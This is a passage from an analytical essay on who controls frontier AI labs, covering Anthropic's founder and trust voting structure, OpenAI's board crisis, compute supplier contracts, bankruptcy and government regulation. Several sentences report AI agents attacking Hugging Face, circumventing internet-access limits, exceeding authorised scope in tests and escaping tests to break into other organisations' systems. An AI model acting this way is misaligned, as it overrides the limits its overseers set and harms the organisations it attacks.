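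The founders may also be able to get around the trust, since thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they and the employees together can overrule it. Employees would use their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If that reading is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when enough employees support it or stay neutral. thezvi also doubts that the trust is a safety body, because it looks more like a body for good corporate governance in general.

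The special vote held by Anthropic's founders can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day period then begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment and the employees' Class E shares expire. The trust would keep its right to appoint a board majority, and Class A holders would decide everything else. According to a Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. Shareholders would still elect only a minority of the board, and only about a third of those seats would come up for a vote in a typical year. Control moves in Aghion and Bolton's model when a business does badly, but at Anthropic it moves only when founders leave, so even a decade of losses would not give shareholders more votes.

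Yasmin Razavi, an Anthropic director, is a general partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own shares in the company. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* puts Spark's stake at about $7 billion, or less than 1 percent of Anthropic. Razavi can argue the investors' case, but as one director she cannot decide anything alone.

### The case for this design, and the objections

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports the company's argument that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A structure that investors cannot easily change lets the company turn down profitable work that conflicts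 with its public purpose. The prospectus warns that such decisions could reduce the value of Class A shares, and that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

The usual objection is that managers stop listening when nobody can remove them. *Misalignment Under the Radar* (2024), an investors' paper on unequal voting, argues that separating votes from ownership insulates insiders from accountability. It cites earlier findings that companies with both unequal share classes and staggered boards returned less than the market, and that large institutions invest less in companies with unequal votes. The devices it lists include the golden share, a single share with special powers, which fairly describes both Class F and Class T. Anthropic disclosed both prominently, so investors at least knew about them.

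UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that the same features also make an unwanted takeover harder. Critics see that as a drawback in ordinary companies, because the threat of a takeover encourages managers to perform. In a company that might build dangerous technology, it could be a benefit if the bidder would be more reckless than the founders. It could also do serious harm if the founders were more reckless, so the design relies heavily on the judgment of those seven people.

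Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit status. But *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, by Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, reports that investors ordered far more shares than were available, and the price rose about 38 percent on the first day. The sale shows that investors will pay more than $90 billion for shares that don't give them control, though it doesn't rule out a discount, since shares with effective votes might have sold for even more.

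### OpenAI before and after its board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit whose board also governed its for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no seat on the board. On 17 November the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

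OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the dismissal last. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

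Most of OpenAI's value at the time lay in its staff's skills, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable because Microsoft could pay them and supply chips. The staff were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Microsoft therefore helped to reverse the board's decision without having a vote, but it needed the employees to do it.

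When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, with about 27 percent going to Microsoft and 26 percent to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Although its stake is slightly smaller, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. Its safety committee can also stop the release of a model. Microsoft received specific contractual rights, including use of OpenAI's technology until 2032, while the foundation kept the residual rights. But the two boards have mostly the same members, so the foundation would largely be checking its own directors' work.

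Amazon has tried a different kind of influence by making $35 billion of its pledge to OpenAI conditional on an IPO or artificial general intelligence. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to list its shares, but gives Amazon no power to force it to. OpenAI postponed its IPO. Altman said the delay was to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, while Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Software Claude* (2026) reports that safety was one of several reasons. Falling technology shares may have been another. The prospect of $35 billion did not prevent the delay, but this is weaker evidence of the limits of Amazon's influence than a refusal to list would be, since OpenAI may still collect the money later.

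### Founders' votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI belong to the companies that pay for most of their computing, so the premise that investors control AI companies fits them better. But the parent companies' shareholders have little control.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of a class of stock with ten votes per share. If a founder owns a fraction s of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's share of the votes is:

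10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

This reaches one half when s is 1/11, or about 9 percent of the stock. Alphabet also has non-voting shares, which further reduce the stock needed for half the votes. In 2025 Page and Brin together had slightly more than half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of the stock, and the $60 billion of non-voting shares that Meta plans to sell would not change his share of the votes. SpaceX adopted two classes of stock before its IPO in June, giving Elon Musk shares with extra votes.

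The Straits Times reports that activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and that the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue. The shareholders owned most of the company but could not change its policy.

Musk and Zuckerberg each have personal control of their companies, whereas at Anthropic four of seven founders must agree. In all these companies, though, fewer people control ordinary shareholder votes than supplied the capital. Investors' lack of control is therefore no reassurance to someone worried about concentrated power, but it does mean that who supplied the money explains less about who holds that power.

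### Who decided to pause

Voting rights show what people could do. Decisions show more, but only where investors, founders, staff and rivals wanted different things.

OpenAI made several costly safety decisions in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. In September it paused other training and tool use by its most capable models, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

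The pauses are weak evidence about investors' power, because investors may have wanted them too. A company whose software has just broken into another company risks lawsuits, new rules and the loss of customers. OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is better evidence. OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at the time, and the wish to impress new investors was probably a reason to release the model. Releasing it would also have helped OpenAI compete with Anthropic, which had released Claude Opus 5.5 a week earlier. No public account shows that investors or staff demanded the decision to shelve it. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's managers decided the model was not safe enough, though the board could have forced the same result. The managers may also have thought that another incident would cost more than a delay, in which case investors' interests still mattered.

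Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Investors probably welcomed the change, but they had no votes with which to force it. Competition is a better explanation, since a company that stops alone may fall behind without making the technology any safer.

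The prospectus follows the same reasoning. thezvi reads it as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do so.

Capital does play an indirect part in this explanation. A laboratory that falls behind loses customers, and then finds it harder to raise money for its next model. The founders may therefore have chosen freely and still made roughly the choice investors would have made for them. Anthropic has still paused some work, however. In August it suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Without the pledge, managers decide each time whether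 to pause.

### Influence without votes

Someone who thinks investors control AI companies could reply that they don't need votes to do so. Companies need to raise money again, their employees own shares, and a falling share price hurts the people in charge.

The first of these matters much more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. If OpenAI keeps losing money at its present rate, within a few years it will have to cut its costs, sell far more or persuade investors to put in more money, and investors can refuse even if they have no vote. Anthropic could, for now, ignore almost any investor. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the November share sales brought in about $117.6 billion before fees. The total, roughly $249 billion, is more than three times the $70.7 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments that Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock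 Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* says fall due within a year of September.

Anthropic may not be able to stay independent of investors for long. Business Today puts its commitments due by 2030 at more than $450 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $290 billion, which would also have to cover salaries and other costs. To remain independent, it needs to grow fast, which its investors also want.

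Employees' shares create similar pressure from inside the company. Freedom Bunker reports 1.77 billion employee options, which let staff buy shares for $2.91 on average, and 1.07 billion shares that staff will receive later. At $83 a share, these are worth about $230 billion. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the average is more than $40 million each, though former employees own some of it and it is surely divided very unevenly. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but even half that amount would give staff a strong reason to object to a decision that halved the share price.

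A lower share price also means that a company must sell more of itself to raise the same amount. To raise $50 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic would have to sell about 4 percent of the enlarged company. At half that price, it would have to sell about 8 percent. The founders would lose money but keep their majority of the votes. They have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. If they gave away that 80 percent now, their economic stake would fall to about 2.5 percent, while the Class F share would still have 50.1 percent of general votes. Each founder would still have around $4 billion in shares at the IPO price, so they would still care about the share price. But their personal wealth would constrain them less than their original stakes suggest.

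Delaware law also gives shareholders alone the right to sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purposes properly. In a listed company, owning $2 million of stock is enough. An investor could sue for more profit or for more safety. Courts generally give directors wide discretion, so a lawsuit would be more useful for exposing a decision than for reversing it.

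These pressures limit what founders can do, particularly over several years. A laboratory that refused to sell its models would eventually run out of money, whatever its share classes. But investors who can only refuse to pay can punish a company for slow growth much more easily than they can make it add a particular safeguard or stop a particular training run, because they seldom know enough to judge those choices and cannot make them themselves. At present, investors mostly do not control detailed decisions. It is more plausible that they control the general direction, since a company that needs tens of billions of dollars a year must keep looking like a good investment.

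### Why staff may lose their leverage

Staff decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023 because the company could not work without them. If AI systems take over much of their work, a similar threat to quit may be less effective. Suppose 95 percent of a laboratory's researchers walk out. Output falls to about 5 percent of its former level if people do all the research, but only to 81 percent if AI systems do 80 percent of it without supervision. In the second case, the managers might decide to wait for replacements.

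Even if AI systems did most of a laboratory's work, some employees could still gain leverage by threatening to leave. The systems might depend on a few people to choose experiments, notice mistakes or maintain the computers. Those people would have more leverage than before, because losing them would stop the AI systems' work as well as their own. Former employees could also still warn the public or take what they know to a rival. The threat to leave would weaken most if AI systems could do the whole job at both the laboratory and the rival, since the rival would then have little reason to hire people who left.

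Formal rights may outlast this kind of leverage. Anthropic's employees get Class E votes largely from the stock they have pledged, so automating a job does not directly remove a vote. But the company issues those shares to employees, and its managers choose whom to employ. If the workforce became much smaller, a small group picked by the founders could end up holding the employees' part of the power to overrule the trust.

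If employees had less leverage, boards would gain power in some cases. If OpenAI had been able to run without most of its employees in 2023, its directors might have kept Altman out. A chief executive would also find it easier to ignore researchers who thought a model was too dangerous to release. Investors could gain power as well, because a company that has replaced its researchers with AI depends on fewer people besides those who pay for its chips.

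## What power chip makers, cloud companies and lenders hold

A supplier can influence a company without owning shares in it if the company can't easily do without what the supplier provides. Laboratories rent most of their computing, often from rivals, and some also borrow money. The third premise could therefore still be true if suppliers and lenders can sway laboratories' decisions where shareholders cannot.

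### Hold-up and dependence

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, 1978) analyses the hold-up problem, which arises when a company makes an investment that is worth much more in one business relationship than anywhere else. The other party can then demand better terms, because the company would lose much of the investment's value if it left.

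Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre to one laboratory's design for a rent of $10 billion a year, and nobody else would pay more than $6 billion a year for it. After construction, the laboratory could demand a rent only slightly above $6 billion, and the cloud company would do better to accept than to look for another tenant. Conversely, if moving to another cloud would cost the laboratory $3 billion in engineering work and lost sales, the cloud company could charge it almost that much extra to stay.

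Long contracts that fix price and quantity protect both the cloud company and its customer, but no contract covers everything. The cloud company may still choose which customer gets its newest chips first, and it can ask for a higher price when the contract ends.

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed the more general rule that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B is more dependent the more it wants what A provides and the harder that is to get elsewhere. The size of a contract is therefore a poor guide to a supplier's power. A laboratory that gets 40 percent of its computing from a company it could replace in a month is less dependent on its supplier than one that gets 15 percent from a company it would need two years to replace.

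### What Anthropic owes, and whether it can leave

Until Anthropic published its prospectus, outsiders could see little of what it owed. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic's two largest cloud deals, with Google and Amazon, appeared in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals.

Several totals have circulated since. The $750 billion figure combines more than $600 billion of contracts listed in a draft of the prospectus with up to $150 billion more that Anthropic was negotiating, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026). Another estimate, of up to $807 billion, combined contracts with very different terms, so IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warned against treating it as a fixed liability.

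The latest official total for Anthropic's compute commitments is $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says this total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on more Google chips, and over $20 billion for AMD chips, because those deals have no fixed price.

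The table uses the contract terms in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except for the Google amount, which is a newer figure from Hindustan Times. The shares are correct only if the official total counts each contract in full.

| Supplier | Amount | Share of $900.9 billion | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | About $161 billion | 18% | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | Only after a default |
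| Google | About $121 billion | 13% | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 13% | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 12% | To April 2036 | Only for a serious breach, as with Google |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 5% | To May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
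| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 5% | Into 2033 | In a few cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 5% | Into 2034 | Mostly only if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

These seven account for about 71 percent of the total. The prospectus also mentions other deals without describing them.

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum amount whether or not it uses their computers. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80 percent of the commitments in an earlier draft could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. Reuters also quotes Anthropic's warning that its business could suffer if suppliers' computing is "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

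Google has more influence than its own row shows, because it also designed the chips Anthropic leases from Broadcom. The Google and Broadcom rows add up to 31 percent. But neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel those leases without a default, so Google would find it hard to use them as a threat.

SpaceX is in a better position to threaten Anthropic. It owns xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and either party can end the contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. The contract began at $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes, and will reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. That is twice what Anthropic spent per month on all its computing in the first half of 2026. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it could not replace SpaceX's within 90 days without paying short-term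 prices. When demand exceeded its supply, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a significantly higher cost than under its long-term contracts.

Suppliers could also gain power if Anthropic's growth stalled. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If Anthropic had to ask for more time to pay, each supplier could ask for something in return, such as better access to its models. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay if demand disappoints.

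### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so the cancellation terms of its contracts are mostly secret, but the amounts are better known. S&P Global estimates that OpenAI accounts for half of Oracle's contracted future revenue, which would be about $320 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI promised Microsoft $250 billion. In November 2025, it agreed to pay Amazon $38 billion over seven years, and in February 2026 it added $100 billion over eight years. Three contracts it signed with CoreWeave in 2025 total $22.4 billion.

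By these figures, Oracle and Microsoft will receive almost four-fifths of OpenAI's money. Anthropic's two largest suppliers account for less than a third of its total. OpenAI therefore looks more dependent on its suppliers, but Oracle is also very dependent on OpenAI. Oracle has heavy debts and would struggle to refuse if OpenAI asked for easier terms.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

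In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on what they submitted, describes how the cloud companies could influence the laboratories:

- Some agreements restricted a laboratory's use of other clouds. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.
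- Laboratories had to spend a large part of a cloud company's investment on that company's own services.
- Cloud companies received financial data, details of how models performed and, in some cases, rights to the laboratory's intellectual property. The two sides could also place engineers in each other's offices.
- At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions, and at least one could consult with the laboratory's leaders.

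The FTC's staff found that cloud companies had used their rights to influence laboratories to varying degrees. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and confidentiality rules kept many details out of the public version of their report. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) is a partial dissent, which Melissa Holyoak joined.

The staff saw documents only up to September 2024, and much has changed since. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in January 2025 and its right of first refusal over new capacity in October 2025, when OpenAI made its $250 billion promise. Amazon now sells OpenAI's models.

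In 2023, Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, or $0.8 billion a year. Its current contract requires it to spend at least $110 billion, an average of $11 billion a year. Amazon had invested at least $8 billion in Anthropic by 2025, so most of the money will have to come from customers or other investors.

The FTC was also concerned that Google, Amazon and Microsoft offered the chips they designed only through their own clouds. Anthropic now leases Google's chips through Broadcom, and Amazon plans to sell its chips too.

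Cloud companies still learn a lot about the AI developers that rent computing from them. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that they can see Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate computing. Amazon and Google also handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic could lose customers if a cloud company stopped selling Claude, even if that company kept supplying chips, though customers who wanted Claude badly enough could buy it directly.

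### Suppliers also need their tenants

Alphabet has $924 billion in future purchase commitments, so it needs customers for a lot of equipment. Anthropic has promised Google a sum equal to about 13 percent of those commitments. SpaceX will receive roughly $37 billion a year from Anthropic at full delivery, and losing that revenue would make the next expansion of the Colossus data centres much harder to finance.

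The balance of power between cloud companies and AI laboratories depends heavily on how scarce chips are. While chips are scarce, a cloud company that loses a customer can soon find another, who may pay more. If chips became plentiful, a laboratory free to leave could demand a discount, while one with years left on a fixed contract would have to keep paying the old price.

Laboratories can depend less on any one supplier by learning to use several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and is moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. OpenAI is developing its own chip with Broadcom. Switching chips takes engineering work, partly because programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's widely used software platform, don't run on other companies' chips. A laboratory with its own data centre depends less on cloud companies but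 still needs chip makers, and possibly lenders.

### Who gets scarce chips

Using several chip designs does little to protect a laboratory from a problem at TSMC, which manufactures nearly all advanced chips. But TSMC takes orders from chip designers and does not ordinarily decide which laboratory gets a chip, though it can favour one designer over another by giving it more factory capacity. Nvidia decides which buyers receive its chips first, within limits set by export controls. Cloud companies then divide their chips between their own staff and their customers.

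The best evidence of favouritism concerns cloud companies. One complained in an internal document, quoted by the FTC, that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips at steep discounts. In 2023 a cloud company also admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods but could not sign long contracts. Developers waited months for chips that year, and one said that access required an existing contract or payment in advance.

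Allocation therefore favoured large customers and those able to commit for years. This harms small developers even if the cloud company doesn't intend it, and it gives well-funded developers an advantage beyond the number of chips they can buy. Even favoured partners weren't guaranteed enough chips. The FTC cites a 2024 news report that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow in supplying servers.

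The evidence on Nvidia is thinner. It invested $100 million in CoreWeave in 2023, and CoreWeave became one of the first companies to offer Nvidia's newest chips at scale, ahead of much larger cloud companies. Nvidia had a commercial reason to help CoreWeave, which was not designing rival chips. In 2024 Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip maker Groq, told *The Wall Street Journal* that buyers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to its competitors. As a competitor himself, Ross had an interest in making this complaint, which concerned buyers' fears more than proven delays. Nvidia has said it allocates chips fairly.

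Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic give it a reason to favour them over labs in which it has no stake. They give it less reason to favour one over the other, and I know of no public evidence that it has done so. Google has a stronger motive to withhold computing from Anthropic, since the two compete directly. Yet when Google's parent, Alphabet, ran short of capacity this year, it rented some from other companies and kept Anthropic as a customer. This suggests that Google doesn't automatically take computing back from a rival when it runs short.

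### What lenders can do before and after a default

A loan agreement typically limits how much more the borrower may borrow, which assets it may sell and how much it may pay shareholders. If the borrower breaks one of these terms, it has to ask for a waiver, and the lender can demand higher interest or new conditions. Lenders could in principle ask for a say over which models a laboratory releases, but they have little reason to unless a release might prevent the laboratory from repaying them.

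Lenders can impose more conditions on weak borrowers than on strong ones. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt seems to yield around 8.5 percent. But Anthropic has so much cash after its share sales that lenders have little power over it now.

The outcome of a default depends on the lender's security. In 2023, CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against Nvidia chips, which the lenders could have taken if it had defaulted. In a lease, such as the $63 billion arrangement for Anthropic's chips, investors own the equipment from the start and can take it back. Both lenders and investors would want to find a new user quickly, because chips lose value within a few years.

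A large American AI laboratory that could not pay its debts would probably file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which halts most debt collection while a company reorganises. Its managers would normally stay in charge at first, under a court's supervision. The laboratory would probably need a new loan to keep operating, and the new lender could insist on a sale of the business by a certain date.

The laboratory could also abandon contracts it no longer wanted. The supplier would then have a claim for damages, which usually ranks with the laboratory's other unsecured debts, so even a "non-cancellable" contract doesn't guarantee that the supplier gets paid.

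Suppose a laboratory owes $20 billion to lenders whose collateral is worth $12 billion, $10 billion to ordinary bondholders, and $60 billion in damages to suppliers. The lenders recover $12 billion from the collateral and become unsecured creditors for the remaining $8 billion, which brings unsecured claims to $78 billion. If the laboratory's other assets are worth $15.6 billion, unsecured creditors receive 20 cents on the dollar.

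The suppliers hold 77 percent of those claims. A group of creditors normally accepts a reorganisation plan only if two-thirds of the claims voted, by value, are in favour. If all these creditors voted as one group, the suppliers could together make it reject any plan, though a court can sometimes approve a plan over a group's objections. That blocking power would give considerable influence to suppliers that had no say over the laboratory before its financial trouble.

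If a laboratory went bankrupt, the buildings would stay with their owners and the leased chips with the leasing companies. The models would belong to the laboratory unless it had pledged them to a lender, and the court would probably approve a sale to whoever offered creditors the best deal. A large cloud company that already ran the models would be a natural buyer. Microsoft might not need to bid for OpenAI's models, because its licence lasts until 2032 and American bankruptcy law generally lets licensees keep using patents, copyrights and trade secrets.

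A sale could also remove the laboratory's safety arrangements. The special votes held by Anthropic's founders and trust apply only to Anthropic, so they would not give anyone a vote over a company that bought its models. Likewise, the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint OpenAI's directors would not extend to a company that bought OpenAI's models. A buyer might promise to keep similar safeguards, but creditors would have a financial reason to take a higher bid without that promise.

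### Which decisions suppliers can influence

| Decision | What a supplier or lender could do | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to train | Delay or refuse the chips for a large run | Shortages have slowed laboratories, but no supplier is known to have chosen a model |
| What safeguards to use | Make them a condition of hosting or lending | Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 without review by a joint safety board |
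| Who may use the models | Stop selling them, or sell them on its own terms | Amazon and Google handled almost half of Anthropic's sales in 2025 |
| When to stop | End a contract or refuse new credit | No supplier or lender is known to have forced a leading laboratory to stop |

The GPT-4 case is the clearest example of a supplier affecting safeguards. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed to *The New York Times* that it had used an early version of the model in some tests of its Bing search engine in India. The board that Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review such releases had not approved the tests beforehand. Microsoft could do this because it had a licence to the technology as well as the computers to run it. A company that only rents out chips would have no comparable right to release a model.

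So far, suppliers have mainly influenced how much computing a laboratory gets and how soon. That affects which training runs are possible, but the laboratory still chooses among them. Anthropic, for example, treats its computing as a single pool and decides for itself how much goes to research, training and customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

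Long contracts also make it more expensive to pause AI development. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due within a year of September, or about $5.9 billion a month. If two-thirds of that paid for research and training, pausing both completely would leave about $3.9 billion of capacity idle each month, and Anthropic would still have to pay for most of it. While customers want more computing than Anthropic has, it could recover some of the cost by using the idle chips to serve them, but not if it paused because the models were too dangerous to use.

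## What governments can override

The fourth premise is that no outside authority overrides what the companies decide. Governments spend much less on AI than the companies do, but a government can ban a model without being able to build one. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its most capable models for 18 days. The department's power came from export law, not from owning shares.

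### Public budgets and private spending

The table compares some large public programmes with the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. The American figure comes from the Pentagon's budget request, the European one from the European Commission and the Chinese one from an estimate by Bank of America.

| Government | Programme | Amount | Equivalent in the four companies' spending |
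|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pentagon request for autonomous systems and AI, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion | 7 days |
| European Union | AI "gigafactories", announced in February 2025 | €20 billion, or about $23 billion | 12 days |
| China | Government share of AI capital expenditure in 2025 | Up to 400 billion yuan, or about $56 billion | 28 days |

These figures cover different years and categories, and the public ones are older than the private one, so they can only be compared roughly. The EU also hopes to raise part of its €20 billion from private partners. Gulf governments invest mostly through state-owned companies and funds, which makes their AI budgets hard to separate from their other investments. In October 2025 a group including Abu Dhabi's MGX and the asset manager BlackRock agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, equal to 20 days of the four companies'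 spending. MGX is paying only part of that price.

These governments could spend more. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could match the four companies' spending with roughly a tenth of its budget. It has little reason to do so while private investors are willing to pay.

Staffing an AI regulator costs far less than building data centres. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU's new team for enforcing its AI rules has 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. At an assumed $175,000 each, 160 people would cost $28 million a year, an amount Amazon will spend on capital projects in a little over an hour.

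### Laws and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents from these companies, obtain access to a model for testing, require changes, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, wherever the developer is based.

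If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue in every quarter, 3 percent of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion, or less than 1 percent of its cash after its share sales. Losing European customers would probably hurt it more.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as failures to assess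 risk.

The Commission's main difficulty may be a lack of information rather than legal power. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

Congress has not agreed on a comprehensive AI law, but US states have passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws make companies' decisions more visible, but companies don't need a state's approval to release a model.

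The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force set up to challenge them in court, and a Federal Trade Commission proposal that would treat some of them as already overridden by federal rules. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the challenges to it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill on frontier models failed after the White House called it "unfixable".

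The technology industry has also lost some of these fights. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though an industry group asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At the illustrative price of computing, a run of that size costs about $140 million. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of that computation, so training that model would not have brought Moonshot under the law. High costs make regulation easier, because a government has only a few large companies to watch. If transformative AI became cheap, both capital and a law with this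 kind of threshold would give less control.

### Data centres, chips and exports

A data centre needs land and electricity, which gives local governments a say. In November 2026, voters approved most of the ballot measures to restrict data centres, including 21 in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. Some were outright bans, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Marciniak gives earlier examples from Ireland, where the energy regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres to the grid, and Chile, where an environmental court required the assessment of a project in Santiago to include the effects of climate change.

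Permits affect where and when a company builds, but seldom what it trains. A developer rejected by one county can go to another county or another country. As an example, the Cato Institute, which opposes a national ban on data centres, cites Google's announcement of a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. That is less than a tenth of Alphabet's capital expenditure this year, and the timing does not show that votes against data centres caused it. A national ban, which Senator Bernie Sanders has called for, would be much harder to avoid.

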